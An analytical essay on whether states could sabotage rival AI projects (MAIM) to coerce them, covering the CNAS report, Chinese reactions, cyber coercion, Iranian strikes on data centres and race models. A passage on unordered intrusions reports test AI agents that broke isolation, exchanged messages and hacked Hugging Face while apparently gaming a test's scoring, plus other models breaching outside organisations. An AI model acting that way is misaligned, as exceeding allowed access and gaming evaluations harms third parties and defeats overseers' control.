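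This plan has some advantages over a limited nuclear strike. The first attack doesn't have to kill anyone, and engineers can repair most of the damage, so the rival has less to avenge. The two sides may also have more time to talk. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most projections put months or years between the start of an intelligence recursion and superintelligence, whereas Soviet leaders might have had only minutes to interpret a missile launch. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks the recursion could take only days or weeks. If he is right, a state would not have time to wait for an answer and would have to settle for denial.

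A limited attack might also be unusually good evidence of what the attacker wants. A state with secret access to a rival's project could save that access for one decisive attack. Using it for a small disruption reveals the access and probably ends it. A government that had already decided to wreck the project would be unlikely to waste its best chance this way, so the rival would have some reason to believe that the attacker preferred a deal. Schelling made a similar argument about small nuclear strikes.

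Both governments would also gain from the deal, since each wants to avoid domination by the other and an AI system that nobody controls. Hendrycks and Khoja expect wary states to prefer mutual visibility to a race, and to accept limits only if they can detect and stop cheating. A small attack could show that a state is able to stop cheating.

But the offer would also restrain the attacker, and the plan is most likely to fail at this point. A leading state would have to give up the kind of research it hoped would keep it ahead. A state that demanded limits on its rival's AI while continuing its own would be asking the rival to accept permanent inferiority, and very large demands have a poor record in SCYLLA and North Vietnam.

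### What Stokes recommended for China

The idea of attacking AI projects reached a wider public in August 2026, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes. Stokes had worked on national security for Joe Biden when Biden was vice president. The report deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower standard than superintelligence.

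Press coverage concentrated on bombing. Wilkins (2026) kept the word "consider" in the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, but TechRadar dropped it in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Stokes declined to judge whether or when AGI would arrive and assumed its arrival in order to study the consequences, but TechRadar reported that he thinks it is inevitable.

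In passages that TechRadar quotes, Stokes writes that a state that had fallen behind could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news article, he reasons that governments already accept cyberattacks, up to a point, as normal behaviour below the threshold of war. He calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option, and warns that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the United States and China.

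Stokes's nine recommendations are more cautious than this list of options, and none is to bomb anything or even carry out a cyberattack. The closest to an attack is that the United States should hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Asking a government to rehearse such decisions is still a serious step, and at an online event after publication he urged American agencies to begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify them. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, better ways to track the inputs to AGI development, and preparations to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

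Stokes also presents the attacks as a form of denial. The exercise would be about stopping China, and Dir.bg reports that he does not work out how Beijing would respond to the bombing of its data centres. An exercise on coercion would need a team playing the Chinese government, which would face a demand it could accept but was free to refuse. SCYLLA suggests that the American players would learn most from the mistakes the two teams made about each other.

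The tolerance he describes makes cyberattacks relatively safe, but it also makes them harder to use as warnings, because they become the kind of mild option Kissinger complained about.

Stokes's wider analysis weakens MAIM's assumption that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. He argues that a state would still have to apply AGI to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, and that this might sometimes fail. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. And AGI may arrive gradually, without any moment that outsiders could observe. A state might then threaten to sabotage a bid for dominance that the other government didn't think it was making.

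### The Chinese response

Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily*, responded with a furious commentary that called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The newspaper worried that the idea could become policy when people moved from think tanks into government, stressing that CNAS was close to official Washington and that one of its founders, Kurt Campbell, had later worked in the White House. It also pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons, and promised that China would not let "this fantasy succeed".

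The Shanghai news site Guancha took a similar line in *"鲁莽至极",美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), whose headline begins with the words "reckless in the extreme". It accused the report of using a technology that does not yet exist as an excuse to attack civilian infrastructure, and so of pushing technological competition towards a hot war. William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, had used similar words, telling a reporter that striking data centres because of how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness".

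These are press commentaries, and neither commits the Chinese government to a response. They may be a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would do after an attack, just as Soviet public threats were a poor guide to Soviet planning. But they show how the Chinese public might first hear of a limited cyberattack if the government chose to publicise it. Leaders who had described the attack as terrorism would find it harder to accept the offer that came with it.

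Neither commentary distinguished much between studying an attack and recommending one. The MAIM proposal calls for states to discuss their escalation ladders openly, so that nobody misreads a lower step. But Global Times found "fantasies of force" in just a few pages of open discussion about the upper steps.

### Self-defence or aggression

Rehman and colleagues described the threat to sabotage a superintelligence project as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is self-defence. They argue that the bid for total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act, perhaps even an act of war, and that sabotage is a proportionate way to preserve some balance of power.

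The two descriptions are compatible. A threat can be both coercive and justified, and most governments that relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation thought theirs was. The disagreement is about whether building superintelligence is enough like an attack to justify force. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and many governments extend this to an attack that is about to happen. Training an AI system is far from either. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that the world does not yet regard it as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger.

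They may be right about where the norm is heading, but a state that acted before it had changed would look like the aggressor. Their case is also much stronger for some attacks than others. Briefly interrupting a project that had removed people from its research is easier to defend as proportionate than bombing a data centre that also serves hospitals and banks.

The self-defence argument would also apply to sabotage of American projects. TechRadar asked whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres to preserve itself, if the United States could do the same to China. Because American companies are a few months ahead, Beijing currently has the more natural claim to self-defence, and Hendrycks and Khoja's own example of a frightened state was Russia. An American official who wanted China to accept limited sabotage as a legitimate warning would have to be prepared to accept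 the same from China.

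## Whether sabotage can carry a clear message

A rival government can treat sabotage as a warning only if it knows that somebody attacked it. Leaders in Moscow would have recognized five nuclear explosions in Poland as an attack. But a company whose training run fails will first suspect a technical fault, which is usually the cause.

A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces a new AI model. Meta reported in 2024 that, while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, mostly because of faulty hardware. A saboteur could hide among failures like these for a long time. This would help slow the project, but the owners would not know that someone was telling them to stop.

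### Secrecy and signalling

Intelligence services distinguish between clandestine operations, which hide the act, and covert operations, which hide who is behind it. The owners of an AI project hit by a clandestine attack do not know they were attacked, so they replace parts and question their engineers. After a covert attack, they know that somebody has harmed them but not who did it.

| Kind of sabotage | Does the rival know it was attacked? | Does it know who did it? | Can it receive a demand? |
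|---|---|---|---|
| Clandestine | No | No | No |
| Covert | Yes | Only by guessing | Only by guessing |
| Covert, but admitted in private | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overt | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to work without attribution, but they also want early attacks to serve as messages. It would be hard for a single attack to do both.

Announcing a demand in advance might make the message of sabotage clearer. If China had already said that it would disrupt any project that handed AI research over to AI, an American company that did so and then suffered a string of odd failures could guess who had caused them and why. Delaney similarly argues that because sabotage would probably start small, the early attacks could show the United States what China would not tolerate.

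Guessing who was responsible would be harder than it was in the Cold War, when few countries were likely to bomb a Soviet ally. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has less hope of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja think that even a country's allies would be gravely concerned if it let AI take over its research. The suspects might therefore include Russia, China, American allies, criminals and recently dismissed employees. If Washington made a concession to Beijing over sabotage by Moscow, Beijing would receive an unexpected benefit and the sabotage would continue.

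### An attack admitted in private

A state can also deny an attack in public and admit it in private. Something close to this happened in the Korean War, when Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over North Korea. American officials knew, but both governments kept quiet because an angry American public might have demanded a wider war. The political scientists Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in 2017 that governments can use covert action to communicate, and that the other side's leaders can understand the signal and take it seriously even though their public doesn't know about it.

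The method suits AI sabotage because secrecy makes it easier to give way. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that negotiating under such a threat could look like giving in to blackmail. An American government that received the threat privately could slow its AI projects and, as Delaney suggests, say it was worried about safety, which might be true.

An attacker that claimed responsibility would have to prove it, since any government could take credit for a failure it didn't cause. With several unexpected interruptions a day, there would be many failures to claim. The best proof is to say in advance what will fail and when, but this also gives the victim a chance to prevent it. The attacker could instead describe details that nobody else could know, though that would show the victim where to look.

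The secret would also be hard to keep. In Korea, the two governments largely controlled what their publics learned about the air war. But private companies own the leading American AI projects, and when a commercial data centre fails, its customers notice within minutes. An attacker could avoid alerting customers by disrupting only research systems, which are MAIM's main concern, but it would need to know the data centre well enough to tell those systems apart from the rest.

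A private admission also commits a government less than a public one, because a government that has told only a few foreign officials can drop the matter without embarrassment, and those officials know it. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might take a new one for a bluff. He answers that China could show it was serious by escalating gradually. That is reasonable, but it again depends on Washington being able to recognise the attacks.

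### The record of cyber coercion

Stuxnet is probably the best-known act of cyber sabotage against a state's technical project. Security researchers discovered this malicious software in 2010, after it had damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. By the usual estimate, Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. In 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet, and that its designers wanted Iranian engineers to blame themselves or their equipment.

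Stuxnet came with no demand. It delayed Iran's nuclear program somewhat, though analysts disagree about how much, and Iran went on to install many more centrifuges. It was a modest success as denial, but it is poor evidence about coercion because its designers tried hard to keep Iran from learning that it was being sabotaged.

NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in June 2017, caused a different kind of confusion because the message it displayed was clear but false. The software locked its victims' computers and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, but paying didn't bring the files back. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack. Any real message was presumably for the Ukrainian government, but the software also crippled a Danish shipping company, which would have had trouble recognising it as a limited attack on Ukraine.

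China came closer to a private admission in December 2024. American officials had accused a group of Chinese state hackers, which Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, of breaking into the networks of ports, water utilities and other infrastructure so that China could disrupt them in a war. Beijing publicly denied it. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at the December meeting, which was held in Geneva. Their remarks were indirect, but the Americans present took them as both an admission and a warning.

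This suggests that a government can publicly deny an operation and still use it to warn a rival. But the hackers had tried to stay hidden, and the intrusions became a warning only because the Americans found them. The officials in the room still had to infer what China wanted. There is no public evidence that the warning changed American policy on Taiwan.

Larger studies also find few successes. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examined about 190 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. Only around one in twenty won a concession. They concluded that cyber operations work best alongside other kinds of pressure.

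The figure probably understates how often cyber coercion succeeds, because many of the operations were espionage, which doesn't usually involve asking for concessions. If, for illustration, only 50 of the operations had included a demand, ten concessions would be a success rate of one in five, which is still low for a government to rely on when it believes its survival is at stake.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) explains that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects because attackers have struggled to predict what an operation will do, work within complicated systems of official secrecy, and assemble enough experts. He expects AI agents, which can pursue goals with some autonomy, to help mainly with the shortage of experts.

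More expertise would make large attacks easier, but a limited warning depends more on predicting the attack's effects, because they have to stop where the attacker intended. Attacks that demanded less of the attacker would also be weaker evidence of resolve, because irresolute states could easily carry them out too, as with the strike in the earlier example that barely changed the target's mind.

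### Intrusions that no government ordered

AI agents can now break into a computer network without any person deciding that they should. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

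The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese AI company instead, in a month when Washington was warning Beijing about its research. Chinese officials would have had good reason to suspect a limited American cyberattack. American officials would have truthfully denied ordering one, but they would have said much the same if they had. A victim could also make the opposite mistake and attribute a government's deliberate warning to a runaway test. These possibilities are inferred from the 2026 incidents, and there is no public evidence that any government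 has yet made either mistake.

Wildeford and Delaney had already worried about a harder case, in which "an autonomous swarm with no clear operator" attacks a state and leaves it with nobody to punish. They also expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's hackers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did have an operator, which identified them within about a week. A government able to wait that long would have avoided the first mistake, so patience would help a good deal, at least until AI systems learn to hide evidence of their involvement.

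The possibility of an accident could also give both governments an excuse to back down from a confrontation. An attacker that regretted its warning could blame a badly configured test, and a victim that didn't want to retaliate could pretend to believe that explanation. But the same excuse would also make real warnings easier to ignore.

### Seeing the project and seeing it stop

The attacker also has to know when to send its warning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, which governments would enforce with air strikes if necessary. The proposal relied on outsiders being able to monitor AI progress and interrupt it before anyone built a system smarter than humans, and MAIM relies on much the same assumption.

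Outsiders may not be able to tell how advanced a rival's AI is. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), foreign governments can track a rival's chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than the leading American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

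Progress may also come in bursts, and companies spread their research over many sites. A rival has good reason to look less advanced than it is. Closer spying would reveal more about its progress, but the rival couldn't easily tell whether the spies were there to monitor its research or to steal it.

AI Frontiers describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and sabotage a harmless project, or it might miss a powerful new kind of model until it was too late. The first mistake could be very common even with good intelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of 100 large projects are handing their research over to AI. Foreign analysts correctly identify 4 of them but wrongly accuse a tenth of the other 95. They would then accuse 13 or 14 projects, and only 4 of those could obey a warning to stop, because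 the rest would not be handing their research over to AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM in particular. They are right that a state relying on denial would face the same uncertainty about when to act. But a state relying on coercion must also be able to tell when its rival has complied, so that it can end the pressure.

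Compliance may be even harder to see than progress. A company that put people back in charge of its research would have the same buildings, chips and electricity bills as before. Suppose the attacker checks once a month and each time has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the rival is cheating. A rival that complied for a year would have about a 72 percent chance of being falsely accused at least once. If an accusation meant another attack, complying would protect the rival much less than the attacker had promised.

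An overt cyberattack also gives away the attacker's hidden access, which may be the same access it was using to monitor the project. If so, the attacker would lose that access just when it needed to check the rival's compliance. It would then need other spies or inspections, and inspections require the rival's consent.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In the nearest real case so far, drones struck data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division, on 1 March 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026). The day before, American and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and Iran had retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states, as The Stack reported.

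Even an exploding drone took some time to identify publicly. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and fire, and named drones late on 2 March, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026). Reports still differ on what happened in Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, writes that Iran struck three data centres. In a statement quoted in The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026), Amazon said that drones "directly struck" two facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that a drone strike close to a third facility, in Bahrain, caused damage there.

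The strikes disrupted banks, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran had targeted the Bahrain facility to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Kahn reports that the American military uses Amazon's cloud for some purposes, including running Anthropic's Claude model for intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment on the Fars claim, and it is not known whether the strikes affected any military computing.

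This was a muddled message. Fars gave a reason for attacking the one site that, according to Amazon, no drone had hit directly, but it gave no demand. It was also unclear whether Iran wanted to influence the American armed forces, Amazon or the governments that had let Amazon build there. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) describes the strikes as retaliation, and the evidence probably supports no more than that.

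### The threat to Stargate

Iran's later threats were clearer. At the end of March, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, named 18 companies as potential targets and accused them of taking part in terrorist plots. Thubron's *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center* lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Tesla and Boeing among them. Most of the 18 were American, but the list also included G42, an AI company in the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

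On 3 April, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the IRGC released a video that zoomed in on an apparently empty spot in Abu Dhabi and then revealed Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners. The Next Web (2026) describes it as the first specific installation that the IRGC had marked for destruction. However, Small Wars Journal cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Iran already had 29 technology facilities on its target list in March.

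Zolfaghari said Iran would act if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power plants. According to the text IT Brief quotes, Israel's power plants, energy infrastructure and communications technology would then face "complete and utter annihilation", along with similar companies in the region that had American shareholders.

The threat was a much better signal than the March strikes. It had a named sender and a trigger everyone could recognise, and it asked Washington only to refrain from something. Iran had already shown it was willing to hit data centres, and it seemed to know exactly where this one was. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says the location had not been public and that two people familiar with the matter confirmed the video had it right. Stargate was in effect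 a hostage, like the targets Nixon's planners wanted to spare. But the threat went far beyond one data centre, so it was hardly limited.

Fortune (2026) reported that on 7 April, less than two hours before his deadline, Trump suspended the threatened attacks on bridges and power plants, provided that Iran accepted a two-week ceasefire and reopened the Strait of Hormuz, a vital shipping route.

The timing fits the idea that the threat to Stargate worked, but little else supports it, and the public evidence doesn't show that the threat affected Trump's decision. He had issued his ultimatum to get the strait reopened, which the ceasefire was supposed to achieve. He said he was pausing because the United States had met its military objectives and was close to a peace agreement, according to Fortune, which also reported that China had quietly pushed for a ceasefire. Presidents don't readily admit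 to giving way under threat, so his explanation doesn't settle the matter. But even if Iranian threats influenced him, the danger to power plants and energy supplies across the region would probably have mattered more to him than one unfinished data centre.

The case also differs from MAIM. The sites were commercial, and Iran wasn't trying to stop a rival's AI project. Iran was already under attack in an open war, so striking a data centre added less to its danger than it would have in peacetime. The UAE and its corporate partners owned the threatened project, but Trump would decide whether to bomb the power plants. If a state sabotaged a rival's own project, the loss would fall on the government making the decision, but the sabotage would risk starting a war.

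### What happened to the data centres

The damage outlasted the ceasefire. Amazon had warned in March that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). A second Amazon site in Bahrain suffered damage in April. EnterpriseAM reports that by September the company still could not restore its services in Bahrain or in parts of the UAE. In Bahrain, it had no way left to recover data that customers had not moved before the outage. A fairly small physical attack can therefore do permanent harm to people with no part in the dispute, and the attacker can't reverse it as a reward for compliance. A cyberattack that only interrupted a training run might be easier to reverse.

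The UAE responded by making its data centres harder to hit. Stargate is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 10-square-mile site. In September, Reuters's sources said officials now expected to spread the later phases across the country and were considering air defences and putting some facilities underground or inside mountains. The first phase was going ahead with extra protection, and G42 said work on the campus was progressing as planned.

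Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* presents the redesign as an Iranian success. The Reuters report links it to the war, but says officials began their review soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf states, weeks before the Stargate video. The UAE also still planned to build, but in different locations. According to EnterpriseAM, construction on more than $100 billion of major AI projects across the Gulf has generally continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs.

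A rival that reacted like the UAE would be a serious problem for a state relying on MAIM, because scattered and buried data centres are harder to watch and threaten. But hardening takes time and money. Jones cites a bunker developer's estimates that building underground costs about twice as much as building on the surface and takes more than three years, instead of one and a half to three. The delay might help a state frightened by the project, but it would happen because protection is slow and expensive, not because the project's owners had conceded anything.

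Iran has kept making the threat. In October, *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), an article from the state broadcaster Press TV, warned that further American attacks could endanger data centres, AI facilities and undersea cables. CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes* attributes a similar threat to Iran's security chief.

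The same month, the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, finally told the Gulf states what to do. He announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" and told governments, funds and firms not to give money, land or energy to AI and data companies that aided attacks on Iran. The demand was clear, but the UAE could lose much of the industry it hopes will replace oil if it accepted.

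## Whether the threat of more sabotage would make a rival stop

A government that understands a warning will obey it only if it expects the harm that the attacker is holding back to be worse than giving way. In 1974 the United States was holding back enough warheads to destroy the Soviet Union's cities, which no Soviet leader could have replaced. A state that sabotages an AI project is mostly holding back more sabotage, and its rival can replace damaged chips by buying new ones.

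### How long bombing would delay a rival

One quantitative model estimates how far an attack with bombs or missiles would set back AI development in the United States or China. Bombing is near the top of the escalation ladder that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described, so the model's results roughly indicate how much worse the later steps could be than a first cyberattack.

The model's target is the amount of "effective" computation a developer would need to reach superintelligence. Effective computation rises with better algorithms as well as extra chips, so if researchers find a way to train the same system with half the calculations, each chip counts as two. Three forecasts determine when a country reaches the target: how fast the world's stock of AI chips grows, how many of them the country has and at which sites, and how quickly its researchers improve their algorithms. More chips also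 speed up that research, because researchers need them for experiments. China starts with an estimated 14 percent of the world's computing power. Its share falls to 9 percent by the date of the attack, on the assumption that China will find it harder to import or smuggle chips.

To simulate an attack, the modeller removes some of the country's chips, or some of its future supply, on a chosen date and compares the new timeline with the old one.

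| Attack | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, against data centres | 50 to 90 percent of present computing power, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, against the supply chain | The factories that make and package the most advanced chips | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Both | Much the same peak, but the attack stays effective until later |
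| Maximal | Both, and then 90 percent of new computing power every month | The longest delay |

Destroying 90 percent of a country's chips delays it only briefly because its stock is growing so fast. In an invented example, a country has 100 units of computing power, and the total would double every year, to 200 and then 400. An attack destroys 90 units, but the factories still deliver 100 new units in the first year and 200 in the second. After two years the country has 310 units instead of 400, putting it about four months behind.

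Attacking the chip factories would do the most damage years before a developer gets close to superintelligence, when the attacker has the least evidence that the project is dangerous. No more than about ten plants make and package the most advanced chips, and losing them would probably remove over 90 percent of new supply for years. But a developer close to superintelligence already owns most of the chips it needs.

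In the model, no attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. The attacker would also have to destroy several dozen sites, some with more than one building.

An attacker has little room for a limited strike. Destroying one data centre would barely delay the rival, and delaying it by years would take a bombing campaign across the homeland of a nuclear power. If destroying five data centres were enough to stop the project, the attacker might destroy one as a warning and threaten the other four.

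The estimates depend on some strong assumptions. One is that the rival keeps building on its original schedule, whatever the expense. Investors and insurers might not want to pay for buildings that had just been bombed, though a government might pay instead. Another is that AI systems will speed up research enough for algorithms to improve very quickly. If they don't, a loss of chips would matter for longer.

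The model covers only computing power and its supply chain. It leaves out cyberattacks and attacks on other targets, such as the electricity grid. So it can't show whether MAIM as a whole would work, but it suggests that bombing data centres is a weaker final threat than it sounds.

### What a delay would cost

In a nuclear standoff, a delay rarely changes much. If sabotage had held up a Soviet missile programme for two years, the Soviet Union would still have had enough missiles to destroy the United States, and both countries would have been about as vulnerable as before. But in an AI race, a two-year delay might let a rival gain a permanent lead.

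Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, and a Chinese attack sets it back two years. If China carries on with its own research, it ends up 18 months ahead. If China has stopped too, the United States loses money and time but keeps its lead.

The delay would therefore frighten the United States mainly if China kept racing. But if China meant to race regardless, it could not use this fear to make the United States stop, because the United States would fall behind whether or not it stopped. China would have to promise to stop if the United States did, and threaten to continue otherwise. The United States could then roughly preserve the present balance by stopping, but would lose its lead if it refused. Delaney expects that a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI. He also thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged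 American projects while racing ahead.

Time pressure would make the talks harder. Researchers can keep working while diplomats negotiate, whereas a ceasefire in Germany would have stopped both armies where they stood. An AI company could use a pause in sabotage to finish a training run, just as Hanoi used pauses in American bombing to repair its roads. The attacker would therefore want the research to stop before talks began, but that would be asking the rival to concede the main point before negotiating.

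All this assumes that a lead of a year or two would be decisive. The political scientist Michael Mazarr of RAND disagrees. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and he expects even a brilliant scientific discovery to take years of testing and manufacturing to become an advantage. If he is right, a state has less reason to sabotage its rival, and the rival has less reason to fear the delay. The coercive value of sabotage depends on both governments believing that a sudden, decisive lead is possible, and by most accounts Chinese experts don't yet believe this.

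### How the target could respond

The cheapest response in the delay model is to pool the surviving chips. A government could take control of nine-tenths of the country's remaining and future computing power and give it to the leading AI company for research. Ordinary customers would lose their services. In the model, this nearly cancelled the effect of the medium attack.

After a lighter attack on chip factories alone, pooling computing power could leave the leading company with more of it than if nobody had attacked. For example, China might blockade Taiwan to slow American AI, but frighten the US government into starting a national project that moved faster. A limited attack is especially likely to backfire this way because it causes alarm without destroying much.

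However, a country that had already pooled its computing power would have fewer spare chips to call on after an attack. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, China will probably centralise its computing power anyway, so that at least one of its laboratories can keep close to the Americans. Clusters of 100,000 chips or more would also be easier to find and hit.

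A government could also protect its projects by burying them, hiding them or spreading them out. Mazarr recommends all of this, along with active defences and spare capacity. Delaney thinks the United States might continue development in underground data centres, or by training a single model across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily. Protecting them would take time and effort the developer could otherwise devote to research.

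They are probably right about the next few years. But the UAE began considering underground sites within months of the Iranian drone strikes, so a government that expects a long contest may well accept the delay. Hiding data centres would harm the attacker's plan more than burying them, because a deal to limit AI research requires each side to see what the other is doing. CSIS expects China to conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses. If a small attack gave China another reason to hide its data centres, the agreement that the attack was meant to produce would be harder to verify.

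The target might also hurry, because a government that has just lost one training run to sabotage and expects to lose more has a reason to finish before the next attack. Mazarr and his colleagues at RAND warn that a state that reached superintelligence first might be able to prevent any attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want the threat to steer developers towards slower and safer methods, but developers could just as easily respond by skipping a safety test.

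Finally, the target could hit back. David Abecassis, who wrote the essay for MIRI, has seen this repeatedly in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, in which players act as governments and companies. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both AI projects. Abecassis had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in a game, though he said his sample was small.

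These games are weak evidence, since the players knew how the exercise was supposed to work and no real data centres were lost. But they suggest that both governments could plausibly come to accept sabotage as a routine loss, an outcome that neither supporters nor critics of MAIM discuss at length. Each new attack would then be only a nuisance, and a government that wanted to send a warning would have to do something noticeably worse.

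Instead of attacking AI projects, a government could retaliate against military bases abroad, as the Soviet team in SCYLLA did on Guam. The delay model suggests that China would do worse in an exchange of bombing. It would have to destroy more sites with forces less able to reach them, and its own AI companies depend heavily on Nvidia chips from some of the factories it would be attacking. A Chinese threat to escalate from cyberattacks to missiles is therefore hard to believe, even though China has more reason to want the leader to slow down.

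### Racing in spite of the danger

Both governments might keep going even if they thought superintelligence could kill everyone. Tan (2026) explains why in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, two states race to deploy a powerful AI. The first to deploy wins a prize if the AI is safe, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it isn't.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment reduces a state's payoff by 10, and there is an even chance that the AI is safe. An unsafe AI would reduce each state's payoff by 200. A state that goes first expects 50 from the prize, minus 100 from the risk of catastrophe and 10 for deployment, for a total of minus 60. A state that waits for its rival to go first gets no prize and faces the same risk of catastrophe, so it expects minus 100. A state therefore does better to deploy first, even though its expected payoff is negative.

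Making the catastrophe five times worse would not change the state's choice, because the state faces the same danger whether it goes first or waits. Going first would then be worth minus 460 and waiting minus 500, so going first would still be better by 40. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which a state deploys despite an expected loss. With the original numbers, this region covers prizes worth between 20 and 220.

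Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so the worse a war would be, the more reason the state has to wait. He argues that waiting offers no such protection in the AI race, and that the loser has no credible way to strike back once the winner has superintelligence.

The last part of this is doubtful, because a country that lost an AI race would still have its nuclear weapons. Delaney points out that governments can keep nuclear command systems off networks that hackers could reach, and thinks that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably miss dozens of warheads. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report a similar argument by the political scientist James Fearon, who expects that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's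 attempts to find submarines or build a perfect missile shield. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. Nobody can be sure of this, since the argument is about what a machine far more intelligent than people couldn't do.

Tan's result changes a lot if nuclear weapons protect the loser. If they let the loser keep 40 percent of the prize, leaving the winner 60 percent, going first is now worth 30 minus 110, or minus 80. Waiting is worth 20 minus 100, which is also minus 80. If the loser could expect to keep more than 40 percent, waiting would be better.

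The weapons help here by protecting the loser. Adding the danger of nuclear war wouldn't have the same effect if a war would hurt both countries equally and was equally likely whichever of them won, because that danger would also cancel out.

Sabotage would not cancel out if it fell only on a state that raced. In the first example, going first is worth 40 more than waiting, so a state would stop racing if it expected to lose more than 40 to sabotage. This gives MAIM some support, because a threat aimed at the racer could stop it even when fear of a shared catastrophe would not. But the loss has to be large compared with the prize. Tan argues that small AI disasters won't slow the race because they leave the prize as valuable as before. Small acts of sabotage have the same weakness unless they convince the racer that much larger losses will follow.

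Each state may also think its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If a government thinks its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 percent chance, the advantage of going first is 60 instead of 40. Tan calls the extra 20 a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. The officials most worried about AI could therefore be the hardest to deter.

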